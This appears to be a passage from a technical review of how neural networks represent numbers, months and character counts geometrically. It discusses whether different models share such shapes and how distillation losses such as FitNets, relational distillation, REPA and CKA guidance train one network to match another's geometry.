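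Fu and colleagues showed the effect of the tokeniser by training transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokeniser split each one into pieces of up to three digits. To add 123,456 and 700,800, the model has to produce 256 as the last piece, because 456 + 800 = 1,256 and the 1 carries over. Each piece of the answer is a sum that wraps around at 1,000. Under both optimisers, these models learned to separate the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number and every sum fitted into a single token, nothing wrapped around. The strongest periods then varied with the optimiser and the random seed, and probes for the remainders stayed near chance.

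The numeral system also sets the periods. Models trained to add in base 15 separated the remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15, while models trained in base 16 did not separate the remainders for any divisor that Fu and colleagues tested. A number template taken from a model that reads decimal text may therefore not suit one trained mainly on hexadecimal code.

Such differences may matter little among today's large language models. In existing models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, the probes for 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. A template that only requires numbers with the same last digit to stay together would probably suit all of them. Neither the probes nor the lists of frequencies can show whether each circle also has the same radius across models.

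### Circles of months and weekdays

Engels and colleagues found their circles of months and weekdays with sparse autoencoders. They grouped similar dictionary directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked for circles in the result. In GPT-2 small, the circles appear at layer 7. Because this method first removes everything outside the group, it finds a circle even when the circle makes up only a small part of the activation, but the resulting plot does not show how large the circle is compared with everything else the model encodes at that token.

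If the circle comes from word statistics, as Karkada and colleagues argue, most models trained on ordinary text should develop one. They found the same kind of shape in simple word embeddings, text-embedding models and large language models. When they deleted the statistics for how often any two months occur together, the months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional word embeddings. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also seasonal, and how often each month occurs near them is enough to recover the months' circular order.

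That test left out May, which is also a common verb. In a language model, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month. A template for all twelve months would therefore fit a later layer better than an early one, and the best layer could differ between models that resolve the ambiguity at different depths.

Štefánik and colleagues tested six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families for a periodic arrangement of months and weekdays. They fitted their sine-wave probe to eleven months and asked it to identify the twelfth, then repeated this for every month. In every model, it identified 11 of 12 months and 6 of 7 weekdays correctly. It always missed the first item in the list, January or Monday. When they reversed the lists, it missed December and Sunday instead, which points to a flaw in the probe. The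 probe can therefore recover calendar order in all three families. But as with the stretched circle, it could identify every month correctly even if the months did not form a true circle.

In all of these studies, the months appear in calendar order around a closed loop. The plane of the loop has to be found separately for each model, and none of the studies compares the loop's radius or the 66 pairwise distances between months across models.

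### Llama adds months as numbers

Engels and colleagues also altered activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded from the results that both models use these circles to calculate with months and weekdays. Feucht and colleagues concluded instead that Llama-3.1-8B, when asked which month is six months after August, treats August as 8, adds 6, and converts 14 into February.

They first looked for where the addition happens by searching for small subspaces whose contents they could copy from one question to another with a predictable effect. For example, copying the month from a question about October into one about April should make the model answer as if it had been asked about October. At the last token of the question, this worked more than 95 per cent of the time just before the MLP of layer 18. Just after the MLP, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, but copying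 the answer now worked almost every time. The MLP at layer 18 therefore seems to combine the two inputs.

The months formed no reliable circle at that token until layers 22 to 25, but at the token for the month named in the question, the circle was visible across the layers.

Copying between month questions and ordinary sums showed that the model instead represents a number at layer 18. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of 6 + 8 into a month question, the model answered "February", and across all sums it was about as accurate as on unaltered month questions. When they copied from month questions into sums, the model output either the expected number or one exactly 100 too high in over 60 per cent of cases, and it never output a month.

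These experiments can also distinguish sums that would share a point on a circle of months. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but after copying, the model produced 9 in one case and 21 in the other. The model had often added correctly even when it gave the wrong month. For questions such as twenty months after October, copying revealed the right sum in 63 per cent of these failures.

The activations at layer 18 do contain circles, but with periods of 2, 5 and 10. On the period-10 circle, 9 sits at 324° and 21 at 36°. Feucht and colleagues found these circles with probes fitted only to ordinary sums, then used the same probes to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to enlarge the circles tenfold to change these answers, so other parts of the activation probably matter too. They also found 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP, that write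 to these circles. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86 per cent.

The two studies may be compatible. The model could get the number 8 from the circle at the token "August", in which case changing that circle would change the answer even though the addition takes place elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model turns 14 into February, so the circle that appears in late layers may matter at that step. They also tested only one model and only forward addition, so models may handle questions such as "Which month comes four months before July?" differently.

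For a template, the token and layer matter as much as the concept. A circle of twelve months imposed on the last token at layer 18 would put sums of 9 and 21 at the same point, although Llama represents them differently there. When Todd and colleagues trained the same model towards an ideal shape, they chose circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 for that token and layer. Other models may well add months in the same way, since periods 2, 5 and 10 recur in many number embeddings, but that similarity doesn't show that they do.

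### Counting the characters in a line

To predict text with limited line width well, a language model has to predict where each line ends. It has to track how many characters the line contains, estimate the width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word fits. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped texts to widths between 15 and 150 characters and averaged the model's layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150.

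The 150 averages lie along a curve that looks like a helix in its three largest principal components and twists further in the next three. Together, these six components account for 95 per cent of the variance. To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues took a line with 42 characters and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they altered only these six components.

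They also explain why the curve needs more than one dimension. If the counts lay along a straight ray from the origin, the activation for 150 would have to be far longer than that for 1. Normalisation would then remove most of the difference, because points on a ray can span at most 180° after rescaling, or 1.2° per count. A curve keeps the activations similar in length and the counts distinguishable. It also lets attention heads compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve against the other, whereas a linear map could only stretch or flip counts on a straight line. In one head, the rotation raises the highest cosine between the two curves from about 0.25 to almost 1, at counts slightly below the line width.

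This argument is a reason to expect a curve in other models, but it does not determine how many dimensions the curve needs. Gurnee and colleagues simulated points on a sphere, where each point attracts its near neighbours and repels all the others. The points formed a rippled curve, and the ripples grew stronger when the sphere had more dimensions or each point attracted fewer neighbours. The ripples in a real model could likewise depend on how precisely it counts and how many dimensions are available for the count.

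T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the analysis on models with public weights, using texts wrapped to 150 characters. In the table, R² is the share of variation in character count that a linear probe predicts at the best layer.

| Model | Best layer | R² | Variance in the first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
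| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

In the models where the probe worked well, the average activations follow a smooth curve in the order of the counts, but in GPT-2 the curve is much noisier. All of these models represent the count most clearly somewhere after their first two layers, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku a probe already reaches an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. Three dimensions capture roughly the same share of variance in the open models as six do in Claude. Some of that difference may come from the texts, since Gurnee and colleagues mixed many line widths and T-Tech used only one.

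T-Tech reports two other properties of the curve that probably aren't facts about the models. One is its direction in the plane of the first two components, which is counterclockwise in Llama and Qwen and clockwise in Gemma-2 and GPT-2. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and flipping one of the two signs reverses the direction.

The other is the curve's period, which is 154 to 155 characters in Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2. T-Tech notes that this matches the line width in the test. Almost any smooth sequence of 150 points should give a similar value. Karkada and colleagues show that when similarity fades with distance along an open sequence, such as a list of years, the main components are slow waves whose length depends on the length of the sequence. In a simple version, the first component rises from −1 to 1 along the sequence, while the second rises from −1 to 1 and returns to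 −1, so together they turn through 270°. T-Tech's reported average turning rates add up to about 260° to 290° over the 150 positions. Repeating the analysis with lines of 80 characters would show whether the period comes from the models or the test.

Models that break lines well do not always have a clear curve. GPT-2 has the weakest curve and predicts only 12 to 20 per cent of line breaks correctly across its four sizes. Pythia-410m reaches 64 per cent, although it is much smaller than the largest GPT-2, and T-Tech attributes the gap mainly to the training text. But the Gemma-3 models predict 64 to 75 per cent correctly, even though the probe for the character count is poor in the one whose activations T-Tech examined. That model may keep track of the line in a form that a linear probe does not capture well, in which case a helix copied from Llama could be the wrong template for it.

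Todd and colleagues independently examined Llama-3.1-8B and also found the count most readable at layer 5, where three components held 96.8 per cent of the variance of the averages. Removing those three components greatly increased the model's line-break errors, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. An ideal helix fitted to the activations of individual tokens accounted for 69 per cent of their variance, so the shape only approximates the activations even in the model it was taken from. Neither Todd and colleagues nor T-Tech aligned one model's curve with another's, although 150 counts would be enough to fit a rotation on some and test it on the rest.

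## Can models behave alike with different geometry, or differently with the same one?

A shape that recurs in many models may be the only one that works, or one of several that work equally well. If there are several, a template taken from a donor model imposes an arbitrary choice, and there may be good reason for another model to use a different one. In simple networks, one can prove that many hidden shapes support the same function and determine what conditions would favor one of them.

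### One function, many hidden shapes

The simplest case is a network with two layers and no nonlinear step. It turns an input x into a hidden activation h = W₁x and then into an output y = W₂h. Take any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output is

W₂Q⁻¹·QW₁x = W₂W₁x

which is the same as before for every input, but every hidden activation has changed from h to Qh.

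Suppose the input is a month's position u(m) on the unit circle and the network only has to return it. If W₁ and W₂ leave vectors unchanged, the hidden months form a circle. If Q multiplies the first coordinate by three, they form the ellipse from the earlier examples, and using a circular template gives wrong readings. No test of the outputs could distinguish the two networks.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derive all the optimal solutions for such networks and show that the hidden layer can vary in more ways than Q allows. It can also represent any input directions that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the second layer cancels them. In one example, the network links items to their places in a hierarchy. They chose weights that arrange the items' hidden activations in the outline of an elephant without changing the outputs, so the distances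 between those activations no longer reflect the hierarchy.

Normalisation rules out an arbitrary invertible Q in a transformer's residual stream, but an attention head allows it. One matrix computes the vectors that the head moves between positions, and a second writes them back to the stream. Between the two, the head only takes weighted sums, so the second matrix can undo any invertible Q applied in the first. A template for those intermediate vectors would therefore have no unique shape to match.

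### When the function fixes the shape

The freedom disappears if the network also has to keep its weights small. In the example with the months, let s be the factor by which the first layer stretches the first coordinate, so that the second layer has to shrink it by s. The sum of the squared weights is

s² + 1/s² + 2

This is 4 for the circle (s = 1), which is the minimum, and 11.1 for the ellipse (s = 3). More generally, if the whole network has to stretch some direction by a factor σ, the weight norm is smallest when each layer stretches it by √σ. Braun and colleagues prove that all solutions of least weight norm have hidden activations that differ only by a rotation. The hidden shape still depends on the task. In a network that had to stretch its first coordinate ninefold, for example, the months would lie on the ellipse.

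They test several other requirements in the same way.

| Requirement on the network | Does it fix the hidden distances? |
|---|---|
| Lowest error on the training inputs | No |
| Lowest error on a second set of inputs | No |
| Least sensitivity to noise in the inputs | No |
| Least sensitivity to noise in the weights | Yes |
| Smallest weights | Yes |
| Smallest hidden activations and second-layer weights | Yes |

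Input noise passes through both layers, so its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for every solution in the example. Noise in the weights has a larger effect when W₂ or the hidden activation is large, because an error in W₁ is multiplied by W₂ and an error in W₂ is multiplied by the hidden activation. If every weight in the months example has independent noise of small variance v, the expected squared error per month is about 4v for the circle and 11.1v for the ellipse.

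These requirements do not all lead to the same geometry. Minimising the size of the weights and minimising sensitivity to weight noise lead to the same geometry when the inputs have equal variance in every direction, as the months do here, but generally lead to different ones otherwise. Two networks could therefore compute the same function with different geometries, even if each network's requirement allowed only one.

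Braun and colleagues have not proved this for nonlinear networks, but their experiments support the same conclusion. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same class for every training image. They also changed networks in ways that preserve the output exactly, such as adding neurons that no later layer uses. Most of the changes that enlarged the representation made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

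We can't tell from any of this which solution training will reach. *Learning the identity* (2026) shows that in small solvable models, stochastic gradient descent tends to reach the same characteristic solutions from different random starting points, although infinitely many others compute the same function. This tendency could explain why separately trained models agree as much as they do. It supports carrying a template over, with a free rotation, when the second model learns nearly the same function under similar training pressures. Changing the optimiser or weight penalty could weaken that support without affecting the model's performance.

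### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition, in which sums wrap round as hours do on a clock, is the best-studied case of trained networks that may solve the same task in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers, with sums wrapping round at 59. The paper describes two procedures, both of which start by placing each number on a circle. In a simpler example with 12 numbers, each number a sits at the angle 30°·a.

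The procedure they call the clock adds the angles. For 8 + 6, the angles are 240° and 180°, which sum to 420°, or 60° after a full turn, and 60° is the position of 2. The network can get there by multiplying coordinates. With α and β for the two angles,

cos(α + β) = cos α·cos β − sin α·sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α·cos β + cos α·sin β

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(30°·(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right one.

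The pizza procedure averages the two points instead. The average of 8 and 6 lies halfway between them, at 210°, and 0.87 from the centre. The sum 1 + 1 also equals 2, and its average lies at 30°, at distance 1. All pairs that add up to 2 lie on this one line through the centre, so the network has to find the line, which amounts to finding the right pair of opposite pizza slices. It can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Doubling the angle turns both 30° and 210° into 60°. The score for answer c is now

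|cos(15°·(a − b))| · cos(30°·(a + b − c))

The first factor is zero when a and b are opposite each other. The averages of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 both fall at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. A pizza network was 32.8 per cent accurate when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91.4 per cent accurate when they kept three.

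The procedure a network learned depended on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied how far attention could depart from fixed, equal weights. Networks with little freedom mostly learned the pizza, and those with more learned the clock. Wider networks needed more freedom before they learned the clock. The clock uses multiplication, which attention can perform, and the pizza uses absolute values, which are easy to compute with the MLP's nonlinearity.

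A circular template for the input numbers would suit both kinds of network, but no single template for the combined pair would, because the clock puts 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 at the same point and the pizza puts them on opposite sides of the centre. Even the input numbers do not always form a circle. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, met the study's criterion for circular embeddings. The criterion is strict, requiring the four largest components to be almost pure waves, but some of the networks that failed it had clearly different shapes, such as a line.

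### Are the clock and the pizza the same?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the difference is smaller than it looks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both procedures as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the trained networks, each group of neurons responds to a range of answers that lie close together on that group's circle, and only the right answer falls within every group's range. In clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs, the number of circles grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

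The agreement here is on an algorithm, and McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits can carry it out. It therefore corresponds to the weak universality that Barez and colleagues describe, which is not enough to justify a fixed template.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compare the shapes by examining together the inputs to all the neurons in the first MLP layer that share a circle. In both a clock and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, two components explained over 99 per cent of the variance in these inputs, and the pairs of numbers filled the same disc. Averaging two points on a circle produces this disc. The distribution of preferred number pairs was also nearly the same across 703 trained networks with fixed attention as across 703 with learned attention. They conclude that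 the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

An MLP that received the two numbers' vectors side by side, without adding them, instead learned a torus (the surface of a ring), which takes four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a linear projection of this torus and suggest that universality may mean learning one shape or a projection of it. This is a weak form of agreement for a template, because the projection sends many different pairs to the centre of the disc and no linear map can recover the torus from it. These networks therefore do not match even at level 3, which requires a match only up to an invertible linear map.

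The circles can also differ in the order of the numbers around them. In the plotted examples, the numbers from 0 to 58 go around one of the pizza network's circles 17 times and one of the clock network's circles 21 times. Neighbours on the first circle are 7 apart, so 0 lies next to 7 and 52, while neighbours on the second are 14 apart. The two circles have the same shape, but no number has the same neighbour on both.

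Multiplying every number by 7 and wrapping round at 59 gives the same addition problem, so the task leaves these small networks free to arrange the numbers in orders other than counting order. Karkada and colleagues showed that text does favour calendar order, so the order of the months in a language model should be much more predictable than the order of numbers in these networks.

### The same picture from different parts

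Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Plotting a hidden neuron's response at every pixel also produces a picture, which shows everything that neuron does.

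Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. The first evolved on Picbreeder, a website whose visitors picked images they liked while an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks behind them. The researchers converted it to an ordinary layered network, then made the second by replacing its weights with random ones and training it by gradient descent to draw the skull. The two images look identical, but the hidden neurons represent them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the whole image. They call the trained version a fractured entangled representation and the evolved version a unified factored one.

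One objection is that the trained network might contain the same features along different axes, so that a rotation would reveal them. Kumar and colleagues consider this unlikely because the network's neurons contain fine, irregular patterns unrelated to the skull. They also looked at principal components and changed the weights in random directions, and the disorder remained. Distances offer another test, because rotations preserve them. If every neuron in a layer responds equally to a pixel and its mirror image, the distance between the two activations is zero, and no rotation can make it zero in a layer where the activations differ.

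Later papers dispute the cause of the fracture more than its existence. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network with the evolved network's sparse wiring, and got partly symmetric features. They also cut a dense network from 5,477 weights to 343 by repeatedly removing neurons that nearly duplicated others, which made its features more orderly. Other pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not, and the best depth varied from picture to picture. Architecture therefore contributes to the fracture, though none of their trained networks recovered the evolved solution. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models instead of human visitors. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but had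 no neat controls for the mouth or eyes.

The evidence for language models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues mention that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. Separate internal routines for the two cases could explain this, but so could other causes. The researchers acknowledge that the pictures are a toy domain, and that training on many related examples might unify representations that remain fractured after training on one picture.

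If language models fracture concepts, a donor could represent the months in several unconnected ways, and a template measured in one kind of sentence would capture only one of them. Agreement between models would not show that the shape is a good one, since all of them come from similar training. The shape may matter later even if it makes no difference to current outputs. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares pairs of networks that produce identical pictures, and reports that the networks with unified representations retain earlier learning better.

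### The tool can disagree with itself

Some apparent differences between models come from the method used to analyse them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations from a language model, changing only the random seed. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent recurred across seeds. They found the same instability in three language models and several layers. It was worse for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, than for an older type that penalises total activity.

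The language model was identical each time, so its geometry cannot account for the mismatch. If two different models share 30 per cent of their features, this tool may find no more overlap than that between repeated runs on a single model. The result also shows that the model's activations do not determine a unique dictionary. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break down the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

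For example, four dictionary directions at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° can reconstruct every point on the circle of months, and so can four at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. Every direction in the first set is at least 45° from every direction in the second, but both sets span the same plane.

Something similar seems to happen in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with a new seed. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving predictions. The unstable ones were mostly rare and tied to the surface form of the text, but they fell into subspaces that recurred across seeds. A template that fixes a plane and the distances within it therefore has a firmer basis than one that fixes a single dictionary direction, unless that direction also recurs.

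### The same geometry, different behaviour

Two linear networks can also share the same hidden geometry and compute different functions, even where the function determines the geometry. Suppose the first layer of each network leaves the months on their circle. In one network, the second layer rotates the circle by 30°, so the network returns the next month. In the other, the second layer rotates it by 30° in the opposite direction, so the network returns the previous month. Both networks have identical hidden activations and the smallest possible weights, but they give different outputs for every input.

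In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for this pattern in 16 language models from 8 families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded the activations at the last token of each problem. The main averages cover 14 models, which form 91 pairs.

| Comparison between models | Average CKA |
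|---|---|
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 |
| Problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of 14 solved | 0.830 |
| Problems on which a pair gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| Problems on which a pair gave different answers | 0.951 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| The same models before training | 0.864 |

Usama and Chang locate a model's decision at the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. They conclude that models encode a problem similarly but reason about it differently. Agreement between models was higher on problems that most models failed, except in mathematics, where it was 0.76 on the hard problems and 0.89 on the easy ones. They suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models would tend to use the same one.

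The table supports the narrower conclusion that a high CKA does not imply the same behaviour, since pairs of models can have very similar activations on problems they answer differently. But the absolute scores are hard to interpret, because Usama and Chang did not subtract the level expected by chance. Two unrelated random tables with 224 inputs and 4,096 coordinates have a CKA of 0.95 by the approximation given earlier, though real activations would score lower. The chance level also rises with fewer inputs, which could affect the comparison between same and different answers because the number of problems varies from pair to pair.

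The drop after the decision is also uncertain. The same paper reports an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison and does not explain the discrepancy. Murphy and Brostow corrected for width and found that agreement between model families rose towards the late layers. The high score of untrained models also depends on the measure. When Shang and colleagues compared directions, they got values close to zero for random networks.

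Usama and Chang also did not compare the models' reasoning step by step. They inferred the difference from the late layers and from an experiment on correctness. A probe trained on one model predicted with 66 per cent accuracy whether another would answer correctly, against 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions this probe used changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of answers. Usama and Chang take this as evidence that models share information they do not use. But a model can solve a problem without using a signal of whether it will succeed, so deleting that signal would not necessarily change the answer.

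The more secure part of the result concerns what an observer can infer from finding the template's geometry in a model. Two models could both represent the months on the template's circle even if only one of them uses the circle to add. Stitching would not necessarily reveal this difference, since it succeeded even between a network that relied on colour and one that relied on shape. Detecting it requires intervening in each model, for example by moving August to October's position on the circle and checking whether the answer shifts by two months.

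## How is one network trained to match another's geometry?

Researchers don't have to wait for two networks to share a geometry, because they can train one to adopt the other's. The technique is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns from a trained teacher as well as from data. The student usually copies the teacher's outputs. To make it copy the geometry too, the researcher adds a term that compares the two networks' activations:

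total loss = the student's own task loss + λ · mismatch with the teacher

The number λ sets how much the match counts in training, and the teacher's weights stay fixed. The target is the geometry the teacher computes, including its irregularities, rather than an idealised circle or helix.

### Matching activations through a learned map

Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, wanted to train students that were deeper and thinner than their teachers, so the two networks' activations had different lengths. They added a regressor r, a small trained layer that predicts the teacher's activation from the student's. With h\_T(x) and h\_S(x) for the two activations, the mismatch is

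½ · ‖h\_T(x) − r(h\_S(x))‖²

They first trained the student's lower layers and the regressor on this loss alone. They then trained the whole student on the labels and the teacher's outputs, with no further penalty on the activations. On CIFAR-10, a student with 2.5 million parameters reached 91.6 per cent accuracy, while its 9-million-parameter teacher reached 90.2 per cent. The same student architecture reached only 88.2 per cent when its hidden layers were trained on the class labels instead.

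A linear regressor allows the student's activations to be a rotated, stretched or sheared version of the teacher's, possibly with extra dimensions that the regressor ignores. For a family as small as the twelve months, an affine map can fit every point exactly, so the regressor could bring the loss to zero without any change in the student.

The method is still in use. *GoiBERT* (2026), a pair of compact Vietnamese language models, uses a separate learned projection to map each student layer's 384 coordinates to the teacher's 768.

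### Matching distances and angles

Park, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation*, dropped the learned map and compared relations among inputs. One of their losses divides the distance between two activations by μ, the average distance in the batch:

ψ(i, j) = ‖h\_i − h\_j‖ / μ

The first loss penalises the difference between the teacher's ψ and the student's. A second loss takes three inputs at a time and compares the cosine of the angle at one of them in the teacher with the same cosine in the student.

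Neither loss changes when the student's activations are rotated, shifted or scaled uniformly, but both change when the activations are stretched in one direction. Suppose the teacher has the circle of months and the student has the ellipse three times as long as it is wide. The distances from December to June and from March to September are both 1.45 times the average distance between months on the circle, but 2.04 and 0.68 times the average on the ellipse. The angle at March between December and June grows from 90° to 143°.

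Park and colleagues tested the losses on image retrieval, where a network has to place photographs of the same kind of object close together. The students learned from the teacher's geometry alone, without labels. On photographs of cars, a student with 128 coordinates retrieved a car of the right model first 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.2 per cent for its teacher, which had 512 coordinates. Ordinary training gave 68.8 per cent and the FitNets method 73.1 per cent. On photographs of birds, the best student came within half a percentage point of its teacher.

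A student network that copies the geometry has learned the whole retrieval task, because retrieval depends only on distances. Most networks have to learn more than geometry. Park and colleagues warn that their losses alone are not enough for layers whose individual values matter, such as a classifier's output.

### Matching tables of similarities

In the same year, Tung and Mori (2019), in *Similarity-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, compared tables of inner products. For a batch of b images, they computed the b × b table for each network, scaled every row to length one to get G\_T and G\_S, and penalised

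‖G\_T − G\_S‖² / b²

Rotating or uniformly scaling the teacher's space doesn't affect this loss, but shifting it does, because the loss doesn't centre the activations. Across five teacher-student pairs, the loss reduced the student's error on CIFAR-10 by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points.

Later methods often use a similarity score directly, with 1 − CKA or 1 − RSA as the loss. *MIPIC* (2026) uses CKA to train short embeddings to keep the geometry of longer ones. The table lists the losses roughly from the loosest to the strictest.

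| What the loss compares | Changes to the student that cost nothing |
|---|---|
| Activations, through a learned linear map | rotation, shift, scaling, stretching, shearing, extra dimensions |
| Distance tables, by RSA with Pearson correlation | rotation, shift, uniform scaling, a constant added to every distance |
| Relative distances, or angles | rotation, shift, uniform scaling |
| Inner-product tables, by CKA | rotation, shift, uniform scaling |
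| Inner-product tables with rows scaled to length one | rotation, uniform scaling |
| Activations, coordinate by coordinate | none |

This ranking applies to students with a loss of exactly zero, which training rarely reaches. When the loss is above zero, two losses with the same invariances can favour quite different students.

### Image generators that copy a vision encoder

The best-known recent example comes from image generation. A diffusion transformer learns to generate images by removing noise from them. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, train such a model to match a pretrained vision encoder, usually DINOv2, with a method they call REPA. The encoder receives the clean image and the generator receives a noisy version. For each of the N patches into which both models divide the image, REPA compares the encoder's activation y\_n with the generator's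 activation h\_n:

mismatch = −(1/N) · Σₙ cos(y\_n, p(h\_n))

The projection p is a small MLP trained alongside the generator. It can bend a shape as well as stretch it, so this loss constrains geometry even less than one with a linear map.

FID measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. After 400,000 training steps, a generator with 675 million parameters had an FID of 17.2 without REPA and 7.9 with it. Without REPA, the generator needed 7 million steps to reach 8.3. The advantage was smaller in the final comparison, which used long training and a sampling technique that improves image quality. There, REPA lowered the FID from 2.06 to 1.80.

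Yu and colleagues also measured how closely an ordinary generator matches DINOv2 when it isn't trained to. Agreement grew with model size and training time, but after 7 million steps it was still well below the agreement between DINOv2 and another vision encoder. A generator can therefore benefit from a geometry that it shows little sign of reaching on its own, so a template might be useful even if models don't converge.

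### What the generator gains from the encoder

Yu and colleagues found that encoders whose activations were better for recognising objects were also better targets. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What matters for Representation Alignment*, tested this on 27 encoders and found only a weak relation. The correlation between an encoder's ImageNet accuracy and the generator's FID had a magnitude of 0.26, compared with about 0.85 to 0.89 for measures of spatial structure. One of these measures is the average cosine between nearby image patches minus the average cosine between distant ones.

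For example, an encoder with 1.88 billion parameters and 82.8 per cent accuracy led to an FID of 32.3. An 80-million-parameter version of it, tuned for spatial tasks, had 53.1 per cent accuracy but led to a better FID of about 21. Even SIFT and HOG, two hand-designed image descriptors that predate modern neural networks, improved the generator.

Correlations across encoders can have many causes, so changing a single encoder gives better evidence. Singh and colleagues added DINOv2's vector for the whole image to its activation for each patch. Recognition accuracy rose from 70.7 to 78.5 per cent, but the FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4.

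Shifting every patch of an image by the same vector does not change the distances between them. But REPA compares cosines, and a shift can make different patches look alike by that measure, as it did for the circle of months far from the origin.

Singh and colleagues made two changes to REPA. They subtracted the average patch vector from the encoder's activations and divided each coordinate by its spread across the image. They also replaced the MLP projection with a convolution, which combines neighbouring patches and preserves more of the spatial arrangement. After 100,000 steps, these changes lowered the FID from 32.3 to 18.2 for the large encoder and from 19.1 to 17.0 for DINOv2. After 400,000 steps, they lowered it only from 7.8 to 7.5 for DINOv2.

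Dividing each coordinate by its spread stretches the donor encoder's geometry, so the best target was a modified version of that geometry. The property that predicted success was that nearby patches resemble each other more than distant ones, which is much less specific than a set of distances.

### Guides that have learned nothing

In *Training the Untrainable*, Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) applied geometric matching to networks that normally train badly. They paired layers of the student with layers of a guide network at similar relative depths and added 1 − CKA for every pair to the student's loss. Some guides were fully trained, and others still had their random starting weights.

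| Student and guide | Measure | Student alone | Trained guide | Untrained guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-layer fully connected network, ResNet-18 | ImageNet top-5 accuracy | 1.7% | 7.5% | 13.1% |
| Wide fully connected network, ResNet-18 | ImageNet top-5 accuracy | 34.1% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
| Convolutional network without residual connections, ResNet-50 | ImageNet top-5 accuracy | 70.0% | 78.9% | 68.2% |
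| Recurrent network, transformer | accuracy in copying sequences | 14.4% | 23.3% | 42.6% |
| Transformer, recurrent network | accuracy in telling odd from even counts | 72.0% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
| Recurrent network, transformer | perplexity on text (lower is better) | 69.2 | 40.0 | 59.6 |

Many of these scores are low in absolute terms, partly because Subramaniam and colleagues chose to cover many tasks and did not train the networks to convergence.

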